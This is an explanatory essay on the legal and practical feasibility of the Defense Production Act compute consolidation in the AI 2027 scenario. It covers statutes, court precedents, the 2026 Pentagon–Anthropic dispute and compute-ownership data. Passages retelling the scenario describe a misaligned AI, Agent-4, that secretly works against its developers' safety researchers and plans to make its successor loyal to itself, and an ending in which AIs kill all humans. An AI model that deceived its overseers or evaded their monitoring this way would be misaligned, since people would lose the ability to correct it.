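# The Defense Production Act and the merging of AI companies' computing power in AI 2027

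## What does the government do with the Defense Production Act in AI 2027?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the President direct parts of private industry for national defense. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes, date by date, how AI might develop from 2025 to about 2030. In one of its two endings, the President uses the DPA to shut down the advanced AI projects of five American companies and sell most of their computing power to a sixth, the leading company.

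Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario in April 2025. The co-authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, who works on AI hardware; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who volunteered to rewrite the team's material as a story. They wrote it one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, and threw out whole drafts. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

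The team doesn't treat the dates as firm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In November 2025 the team added a note to the AI Futures Project's web edition of *AI 2027*, explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), but that its median estimates were somewhat later.

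*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads American AI development. The other American developers, the trailing companies, are 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. Much of the contest depends on compute, the specialised chips and data centers that train and run AI models. *AI 2027* gives each side's compute as a share of the world's AI-relevant total. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's hardware supplement, includes in that total any chip at least about a quarter as efficient as Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in wide use in 2024.

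In AI 2027, the progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company does as much research in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, not growth in hardware, and it includes the time experiments take to run.

### August 2027: a plan to take data centers

Early in the story, in February 2027, someone in the administration mentions nationalizing OpenBrain after Chinese spies steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of its Agent-2. The President's advisers from the tech industry argue that nationalization would destroy what makes the company valuable, and the President instead adds stricter security terms to OpenBrain's defense contract. In July the trailing companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain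 has influence with the President.

By August, OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research by a factor of 25, compared with 10 for DeepCent, which is about two months behind. The White House now believes that a small lead in AI could decide a war, and it draws up contingency plans in case America's lead is threatened. Under one plan, the government would use the DPA to "take" the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. The last resort is a Pentagon plan to attack Chinese data centers.

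In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the companies' chief executives resisted the seizure, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", and that the government could perhaps buy them off by bringing them in. The November deal closely follows that suggestion.

The American plan would copy what China has already done, but with far more computing power. From mid-2026, China's leadership merges the country's best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent, with shared data, algorithms and chips. AI 2027 calls this centralization China's only advantage, since China has just 10% of the world's computing power while American companies together have 70%.

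### October 2027: the vote to slow down

OpenBrain's next system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developers didn't intend. OpenBrain's safety researchers collect signs that it is working against them, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious. Before anyone invokes the DPA, the government responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and officials that manages the company.

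The story splits into two endings when the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated older copies until their answers contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has been hiding what it learned about how AI systems work internally so that it could make its successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

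The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but its overseers would quickly notice any serious plotting. The safer design slows research, with a progress multiplier that has barely reached 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. A month of work at Safer-1's rate is worth 20 months of ordinary research on algorithms, rather than the almost six years it was worth at Agent-4's rate. OpenBrain has spent October building a weaker model than it had in September, while DeepCent, which was two months behind at the time of the vote, has continued its research.

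### November 2027: the deal

OpenBrain needs a way to protect its lead without going back to Agent-4, so the President turns to the rival companies. Their leaders want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a "soft nationalization", in which the government takes control through contracts, orders and shared management without full state ownership, in exchange for concessions that include a place inside the project. The President then uses the DPA to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

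AI 2027 gives the terms in a footnote. The companies' leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for the compute instead of holding out for enormous sums. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. AI 2027 states that this cooperation makes the move politically and legally possible.

The November deal is similar in size to the August plan but differs in almost every other way. Under the August plan, the government would have taken the data centers over their owners' objections, whereas in November it negotiates first and there is a nominal sale. The August plan was a response to a threat from abroad, but by November OpenBrain has chosen to give up much of its lead. Neither passage names a provision of the Act, so the legal mechanism is unclear, as is how much the deal depends on the DPA once everyone has agreed.

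The arithmetic is the same in both versions.

| Share of world AI compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other US holders | 50% | 20% |
| China (DeepCent) | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |
| OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent | 2 times | 5 times |

The government moves 30% of the world's compute to OpenBrain, which is 60% of the US compute that OpenBrain didn't already control. The rest of that US compute, 20% of the world's total, stays where it is because it is in small scattered clusters, runs critical applications, or is too hard to gather and bring to the necessary standard of security.

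These shares are rough, and the ratio depends on them. Dean forecasts that each of the two or three largest AI developers will use 15 to 20% of world compute by the end of 2027, so OpenBrain's 20% is at the top of the range. Dean puts China at about 12%, which would cut the final advantage to a little over 4 times. On the other hand, the scenario counts all of China's compute as DeepCent's, although according to a footnote DeepCent can use only about three quarters of it in August. Counting only that part would raise the advantage to between 6 and 7 times. Later data give some support to the underlying trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing their compute faster than the industry as a whole.

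Dean's figures also raise doubts about the word "token". Dean expects the world to have compute equal to about 100 million H100 chips by December 2027, so 30 percentage points is about 30 million of them. At the $15,000 per H100-equivalent that Dean projects for 2027, that hardware would cost some $450 billion. The AI developers don't necessarily own it. Dean separates the owners of compute from its users, and notes that Microsoft rents to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic. OpenBrain's own 20% comes through a partnership with a large cloud provider. The footnote on the deal covers the consent of the trailing companies' leaders, but AI 2027 doesn't say what happens if somebody else owns the chips.

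### Who runs the merged project

The merger brings the rival executives onto the Oversight Committee. It now has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it has absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The members know that whoever commands the AIs may end up with enormous power, and a few of them fantasize about taking over the world. Their rules are mostly an attempt to stop one another:

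- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the written document of goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its AIs to follow.
- The AIs must rank the committee's formal orders above those of individual project leaders, and the leaders' orders above everyone else's.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all conversations with the models. Consumer data is exempt, but consumers don't have the most powerful models anyway.

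Because of the log rule, nobody on the committee can secretly ask the AI for campaign advice during the 2028 election. The members also support different candidates, and they end up giving both major parties the same access to the AI. Congress has no seat on the committee, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee would ever hand its power back.

### What the extra compute buys

By December 2027 the slowdown has used up OpenBrain's lead, and the two sides run AIs of similar ability. OpenBrain's remaining advantage is that it has five times as much compute.

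In earlier years that might not have been enough, because a company short of chips could make up the difference with brilliant researchers. AI 2027 gives the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 as an example. Now AIs do all the research in both countries, so a side with more chips can run more researchers and more of the experiments they need. Compute for experiments is the tighter limit. In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than they would without AI, because there isn't enough compute to test all the ideas. In Dean's forecast the leading company spends 35% of its compute on experiments and only 5 to 10% on running the AI researchers.

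OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again. In February 2028 its new model, Safer-3, has a progress multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent-1. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the "massive compute advantage", but five times the compute has produced a multiplier only a third higher. Compute also isn't the only cause, because American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow China's progress by about 25% in December and 40% by February. AI 2027 calls its multipliers highly uncertain and includes no version in which OpenBrain slows down and keeps only its original 20%, so it illustrates the claim that consolidation rescues the lead but can't really test it.

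The consolidation also alarms China's leaders, who fear that America will build a lead they can never close. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but none of these happens. The crisis ends in July 2028, when the two countries' superintelligent AIs (far better than people at everything) negotiate a settlement. According to the AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario, the United States gets the better deal because China's AI is less capable and has less compute.

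### The race ending and the authors' disclaimer

In the race ending, nobody uses the DPA. The committee instead votes 6 to 4 to keep Agent-4 running, and by November 2027 DeepCent has fallen three months behind. Because OpenBrain's lead is growing, the condition for the August plan is never met. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AIs kill all humans. Comparing the two endings shows that consolidation's role in the plot is to let OpenBrain give up its most capable system and still stay ahead of China.

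Kokotajlo and colleagues call the slowdown ending a forecast, not a recommendation. They first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, then went back to the same branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They say slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they reject many of the choices made in the slowdown ending, without listing which. They describe that ending as their best guess at how people might "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and the right people winning power struggles. They also think it rests on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align the AI systems.

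## Does the Defense Production Act allow this?

The Defense Production Act allows only part of what AI 2027 describes. It lets the President decide whose work a company does first, and it may let the President decide what work a data center does at all. It doesn't clearly allow the government to take data centers from one company and give them to another, and it doesn't let the government impose a token price. The November deal is easier to defend legally than the August plan because the companies agree to it, but their executives can't waive the rights of shareholders, lenders and customers.

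### What remains of the 1950 Act

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles survive. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a report by Congress's in-house research office (Congressional Research Service, 2026), outlines them. Title I covers priority orders and allocation. Title III lets the government use loans and purchases to build up industry. Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date and the rules under which competitors may cooperate.

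The power to compel companies is in section 101, part of Title I. Under the U.S. Code, the President may require that work under defense contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order", and may make any capable company accept such a contract. The same section lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

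Before using section 101 to control how a material circulates in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings more broadly, as a condition of any use of Title I. Under either reading, they would apply to an order as large as the November deal. Shortages would help the government justify the findings. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that AI chips were scarce enough to qualify, and that cloud computing fits the Act's definition of national defense, which has included the protection of critical infrastructure since 2003.

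Title III offers a less coercive method. Section 303 lets the President buy industrial resources "for Government use or resale", so the government could buy chips from the trailing companies and resell them to OpenBrain. But the companies could refuse to sell, and the purchases are meant to support industrial capacity. Moving existing chips between companies doesn't clearly do that. Purchases above $50 million also need an act of Congress, although Presidents regularly waive that rule by declaring that a shortage would severely harm national defense.

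Money is a harder limit. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. The chips in the November deal would cost roughly $450 billion, far more than either sum, so the government could afford them only at something like a token price or with a very large new appropriation.

Section 303 also does not mention buying shares, which a soft nationalization might involve. The Pentagon still cited the section in July 2025 when it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company. In June 2026 a Senate defense panel proposed limits on such stakes and a board to oversee them, as Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

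Two provisions of Title VII matter more to a deal that everyone supports. Section 708 lets competitors make a voluntary agreement at the government's request and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under it. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, explained the appeal of such agreements in June 2026, saying they let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Section 707 protects companies from damages for anything they do to comply with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

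### The requisition power and the steel seizure case

Title II of the 1950 Act let the government seize property, but it expired on June 30, 1953, and Congress has not restored it. While it was in force, the President could requisition equipment or materials only after determining that the need was immediate, that no other source would do, and that attempts to obtain the property on fair terms had failed. The government then had to pay just compensation. A 1951 amendment also let it take land and facilities, along with the equipment inside them, through court condemnation proceedings. That would have covered a data center full of chips.

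In 1952, a year before the Defense Production Act's seizure power expired, the Supreme Court ruled on a seizure made without it. That April, during the Korean War and hours before a planned steel strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on the President's general constitutional powers, and the government's lawyers described the Act's procedure as too cumbersome for the crisis. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman. It held that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him.

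Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson argued that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

*Youngstown* is a serious obstacle to the August plan. A government lawyer could reply that letting a power expire isn't the same as forbidding it, and that section 101 still mentions "facilities". But if section 101 had already allowed outright seizure, Congress would have had little reason to write Title II with its conditions and payments. The threat from DeepCent wouldn't guarantee the government a win either, since Truman lost while American troops were fighting in Korea.

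### How far an order to an AI company can go

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its Claude models. In response, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), which examines what section 101 can compel from an AI company. He finds the priority power well established. The government uses it regularly, including for software, and in Anthropic's case it would require the company to serve the government before other customers, with the same product they get.

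The power to force new contracts on a company and allocate its output goes much further, and courts have barely tested it. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that the government has hardly used allocation since it rationed metals during the Korean War.

Much then depends on whether the company already makes what the government is demanding. Some agencies believe they can order products that a company doesn't normally supply. Baker thinks the Act would have to grant that power clearly, and that it doesn't. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support Baker, because they let companies reject orders for things they don't supply unless the department directs otherwise.

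Both sides could use this distinction. The government could argue that Claude without usage limits is the same model on different terms, and that section 101 lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service, so the government wants a product that nobody can buy. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language "arguably tilts" the question toward the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and training choices might count as speech under the First Amendment.

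Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read vast powers into vague laws. The government would answer that Congress plainly wrote the DPA to direct the economy. But Rozenshtein argues that the doctrine becomes a bigger problem the further an order goes beyond priority access to existing products, and the acts in AI 2027 go far beyond that.

The government might not need to win that argument. Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest while asking a court for an emergency halt to the order, because disobeying is a crime. He also points out that a credible threat can change a company's behavior without any order. The trailing companies' leaders would be negotiating under the same uncertainty.

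### Selling computing time to OpenBrain

This is the easiest of the scenario's acts to defend. OpenBrain already has a defense contract, and under the Commerce Department's system, a contractor with a priority rating passes it down to its suppliers. OpenBrain could therefore place priority orders with cloud companies for the computing time they sell.

The strongest objection is to the size of the order. Priority means that an order is filled first, and an order that took most of a company's compute indefinitely would in effect be allocation. A company that uses all its chips to train its own models could also object that it has never sold computing time, so the order would require a service it doesn't supply.

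Nearly all of these obstacles disappear if the company consents. A willing company can sign a contract, though a formal order would still be useful because section 707 would protect the company if other customers sued over lost capacity. But the Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that section 707 gives companies a defense in court and doesn't oblige the government to reimburse their losses.

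The displaced customers might get nothing from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer whose contract became worthless. If the government took over a cloud company's data centers, the cloud company would have a claim to payment, but the AI companies renting its chips might not.

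### Handing over the data centers

To order companies to hand over the buildings and chips themselves, the government would have to rely on its power to allocate "facilities". Allocation has traditionally meant rationing, or deciding who may use how much of something and for what. Permanently changing the owner is requisition, a power Congress once granted, with conditions, under Title II. The government would be claiming that power under Title I, and I expect a court would reject the claim.

 

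If the owners agree, the government doesn't need the Act, because any company may sell its property. But it would be difficult to get everyone whose consent is required to agree. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders must vote on a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets. Selling its AI computing power might not require a vote at a giant with several other businesses, but it probably would at a company that does little besides AI. Lenders with a claim on the chips would have to release it, and a trailing company that rents its compute can't sell chips that belong to its cloud provider.

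### Closing the AI projects

The government has a better argument here than it might seem. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop producing something or use its facilities for another purpose. In 1942, under an allocation law worded much like section 101, the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment would go to mines more useful to the war effort. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation because it had never taken possession of the mines.

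The main objection is that section 101 lets the President direct resources toward defense work, and a ban on AGI research would go beyond that if it also covered research run on chips OpenBrain didn't need. The companies could also raise a First Amendment objection. Section 101 expressly excludes employment contracts, so the President couldn't use it to send the trailing companies' researchers to OpenBrain.

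A company can close its own project voluntarily, but five competitors that agree to leave a market together have an antitrust problem. The obvious remedy is a voluntary agreement under section 708, but Congress designed that section for cooperation between companies that remain separate, and it probably would not cover a permanent sale of their main assets to a rival. Federal officials could choose not to challenge the merger, but state governments and private parties could still sue.

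### Paying a token price

Nothing in the Act supports a compulsory token price. Section 104 forbids using the Act for price controls unless Congress passes a joint resolution allowing them. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. That usually means the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

The government could owe more than the price of the hardware. The Army took over a laundry for several years during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the lost value of the business as well as for the use of the plant. But under the gold mine ruling, an order that only closed a project might cost the government nothing. The government therefore has a strong financial reason to close projects by order and obtain the chips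 by agreement, as it does in November.

A company can waive its right to compensation, and one precedent suggests the November terms could survive a challenge. In 2008 the government demanded almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan, and AIG's board agreed. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. A trial judge found that the government had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded no damages. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim over the shares because it belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to pursue it.

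Unlike AIG, however, the trailing companies aren't close to bankruptcy. Shareholders could sue the executives personally for exchanging company assets for their own positions in the merged project. If the sale left a company unable to pay its debts, its lenders could ask a court to undo the sale.

The President may use the DPA even though everyone has agreed because a formal order would let the executives claim protection under section 707 for complying with it. Shareholders would answer that the executives had negotiated the order themselves. No court has decided a case like this.

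### Other laws that allow seizure

Some other laws allow seizure more clearly than the DPA does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* cites several of them as additional authority for priority orders. The most promising is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which doesn't require a war. If a company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, the President may take possession of its plant and have a government agency run it, and the company receives fair compensation.

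That would be a sounder basis than section 101 for seizing a data center, but a poor one for consolidating computing power. Section 18 covers "articles or materials", and computing time is a service. The government could seize a data center only after the company refused an order, and would then run it itself instead of passing it to OpenBrain. Two older laws on the same list apply only in wartime or, in one case, when war is imminent.

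The Communications Act lets the President close or take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, again with compensation. A court might not accept that AI training is a form of communication just because data centers send data over wires. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a common basis for sanctions, allows confiscation only of foreign property. A new act of Congress would be the most secure legal basis for the August plan, though it would still have to provide for just compensation.

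### Expiry and proposed changes

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. It lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and later extended it to September 30.

The next extension came in a stopgap funding law. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry to December 11, 2026, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill Congress advanced covered the Act. The President signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On November 30 Congress still hadn't passed a replacement. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026)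 reported that lawmakers expected another stopgap until February or March. That law would keep the DPA in force only if it included another extension, as September's did.

Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, but companies must still fill existing ones. Four sections never expire: the ban on price controls (104), the liability shield (707), voluntary agreements (708) and the review of foreign investment (721). If the Act lapsed in November 2027, the President would lose the powers to compel and to buy, but could still arrange a voluntary agreement.

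The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would renew the rest until September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The bill would allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The President could easily meet that condition by declaring an emergency over AI.

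A proposed time limit would be a bigger problem for the scenario. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the President could control the civilian distribution of a material for at most one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that it was essential. An allocation of chips to OpenBrain that began in November 2027 would have to end by about May 2029, even with the extension.

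Under the bill, large section 303 purchases would no longer need an act of Congress, but the President would lose the power to waive the remaining conditions. The government could buy shares under the DPA only if its total stake stayed below 15% and the company couldn't raise the money privately on reasonable terms. It would also have to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. These limits would prevent the government from using the DPA to take a controlling stake in OpenBrain.

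## Could the government and the companies carry it out?

Events since April 2025 make parts of the November deal easier to believe. Pentagon leaders have threatened to use the DPA against a leading AI company, and rival developers have started renting compute to each other. But the government has never used the Act to move one company's compute to a competitor. Cloud companies own most of the chips and would have little reason to accept a nominal price, and no American developer currently has a lead like OpenBrain's.

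### The threat against Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over a new military platform, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

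According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would either compel it under the DPA or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

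In its two threats, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. In the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, the lawyer who had argued that the Act covers cloud computing, said that nobody had ever used it to dictate a company's terms of service. He also thought the administration was counting on Anthropic to give in.

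Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal supply-chain designation followed within days. The Pentagon probably chose the designation over the DPA because it thought it could manage without Anthropic. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A DPA order would also have left the military depending on a company it had just coerced, whereas the designation didn't require Anthropic's cooperation.

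Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under one of the two laws. The court counted the DPA threat against the government, since officials would be unlikely to try to compel service from a company they believed to be a saboteur. The judge also cited an email in which a senior Pentagon official told Amodei, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

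The case in Washington, by contrast, has so far gone against Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court there refused in April to pause the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by 2 to 1. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

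The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's product on its own terms and never proposed giving anything to a rival, but the dispute is still relevant to the scenario. Anthropic refused the government at the risk of losing contracts that it valued at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while in AI 2027 the leaders of all the trailing companies agree. The courts were also slow, with the California judgment coming more than five months after Anthropic sued. A similar delay after November 2027 would last until about May 2028, and OpenBrain has already pulled ahead by February. But a court might act faster on a physical seizure, as the Supreme Court did in *Youngstown*, which it decided within two months of Truman's order.

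### Nvidia, munitions and fuel

In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed threatening Nvidia's board with the DPA to get Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive. Huang had resigned on November 12 over an affair, and the board brought him back on November 23. A defense official said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

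The Act gives the President no power over who runs a private company, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out. But an administration official told the *Washington Post* that the government could use the Act to make Nvidia shift production toward less profitable military work. If the report is right, officials were considering using an order the law might allow to pressure Nvidia into reinstating Huang, which the law doesn't let them require. In the November deal, the government could likewise threaten a lawful priority order to persuade a company to sell its data centers.

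It isn't clear that anyone made the threat or needed to. Trump said he had persuaded the board himself, and Vice President JD Vance reportedly helped reassure the directors that the administration didn't consider Huang a security threat. The administration was also trying to restore a successful company's leadership, which is much easier to defend politically than closing five AI projects. Cook notes that influential people in Silicon Valley had lobbied Trump and Vance on Huang's behalf. The trailing companies' leaders would presumably lobby just as hard against a seizure.

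The administration's other uses of the Act in 2026 were more conventional. In June it used the DPA to rebuild weapon stocks depleted by the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that Trump announced in October that the government would spend $150 million under the Act to increase gasoline and diesel production. These cases show that the President is comfortable using the DPA to increase production. They provide little evidence about taking a scarce resource from one company to give to another, because no company had to give up its business.

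### What the companies would gain and lose

The executives of the trailing companies have understandable reasons to accept the deal. They get seats on the committee that controls the most powerful AI in the country, and they leave an expensive race they were losing. If they believe OpenBrain will soon make their own products worthless, a share of control over OpenBrain is worth more to them than their chips.

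Most of these benefits go to the executives personally, while the shareholders bear the cost. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. That figure is probably too low now, because Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of the year and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company like that might survive for a while on its existing models, but without the compute to train new ones it would lose most of what its investors paid for.

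The owners of data centers would also be giving up a large income. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data center full of recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At the end of 2025, 30% of the world's working AI compute would have drawn about 5 gigawatts, judging by the ratio of chips to power at OpenAI. At that rate, renting it out would have earned roughly $120 billion a year. The world's compute tripled in 2025, so the figure for late 2027 should be much higher.

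Rival AI companies do transfer compute to each other, but they charge for it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data center and all of another, Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. This is the closest real event to the November deal, because xAI handed over a large part of its compute to a stronger competitor without a government order. xAI kept its own AI project and expanded elsewhere.

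Payment in OpenBrain shares would be more realistic than a token sum. The government wouldn't need to find hundreds of billions of dollars, and the trailing companies' shareholders would keep a stake in whatever their chips helped build. OpenBrain's existing owners would have to accept a much smaller share of the company, but they would get most of their rivals' compute in return.

Even a fair price leaves a coordination problem. Each trailing company would do best if the other four sold and it didn't, because it would then be OpenBrain's only serious American competitor and could pick up the others' customers. Even if four of the five had already agreed to sell, the government could use the threat of a DPA order to press the last one. Anthropic's refusal in February suggests that the threat might not be enough.

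### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's total. AI 2027 puts the share of all American companies combined at 70%.

The leading AI developers mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major dedicated AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used before SpaceX bought it.

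Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five largest developers was using at the end of 2025. The shares below assume Epoch AI's reference figure of 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% |
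| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | 38% |

If OpenAI had taken over every chip the other four were using, it would have had 38% of world compute instead of the scenario's 50%. These estimates are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, which Epoch AI also considers possible, the five companies would have had about half the total.

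The scenario's shares look more reasonable for late 2027. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, while the world's total has been tripling. If both trends continued until November 2027, OpenAI would have about 19% of the total, close to OpenBrain's 20%. But China's share looks too high. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was falling, although that figure excludes any chips they rent abroad.

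If a trailing company rents its chips instead of owning them, the government could ask the cloud company to transfer the lease to OpenBrain. That would be faster than selling data centers, because nobody would need to move or sell any hardware. But the cloud company would expect OpenBrain to pay the same rent as the old tenant, and the old tenant's chief executive couldn't offer a discount on the cloud company's behalf. The token price would then cover only the right to take over the lease, and OpenBrain would still need tens of billions of dollars a year for the extra rent.

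Google would be in an especially awkward position because it rents chips to Anthropic and also owns a leading AI developer, Google DeepMind. If the government chose OpenAI to receive the computing power, it would be asking Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, to close its own advanced AI project and supply a competitor.

### Choosing a recipient when no company has a clear lead

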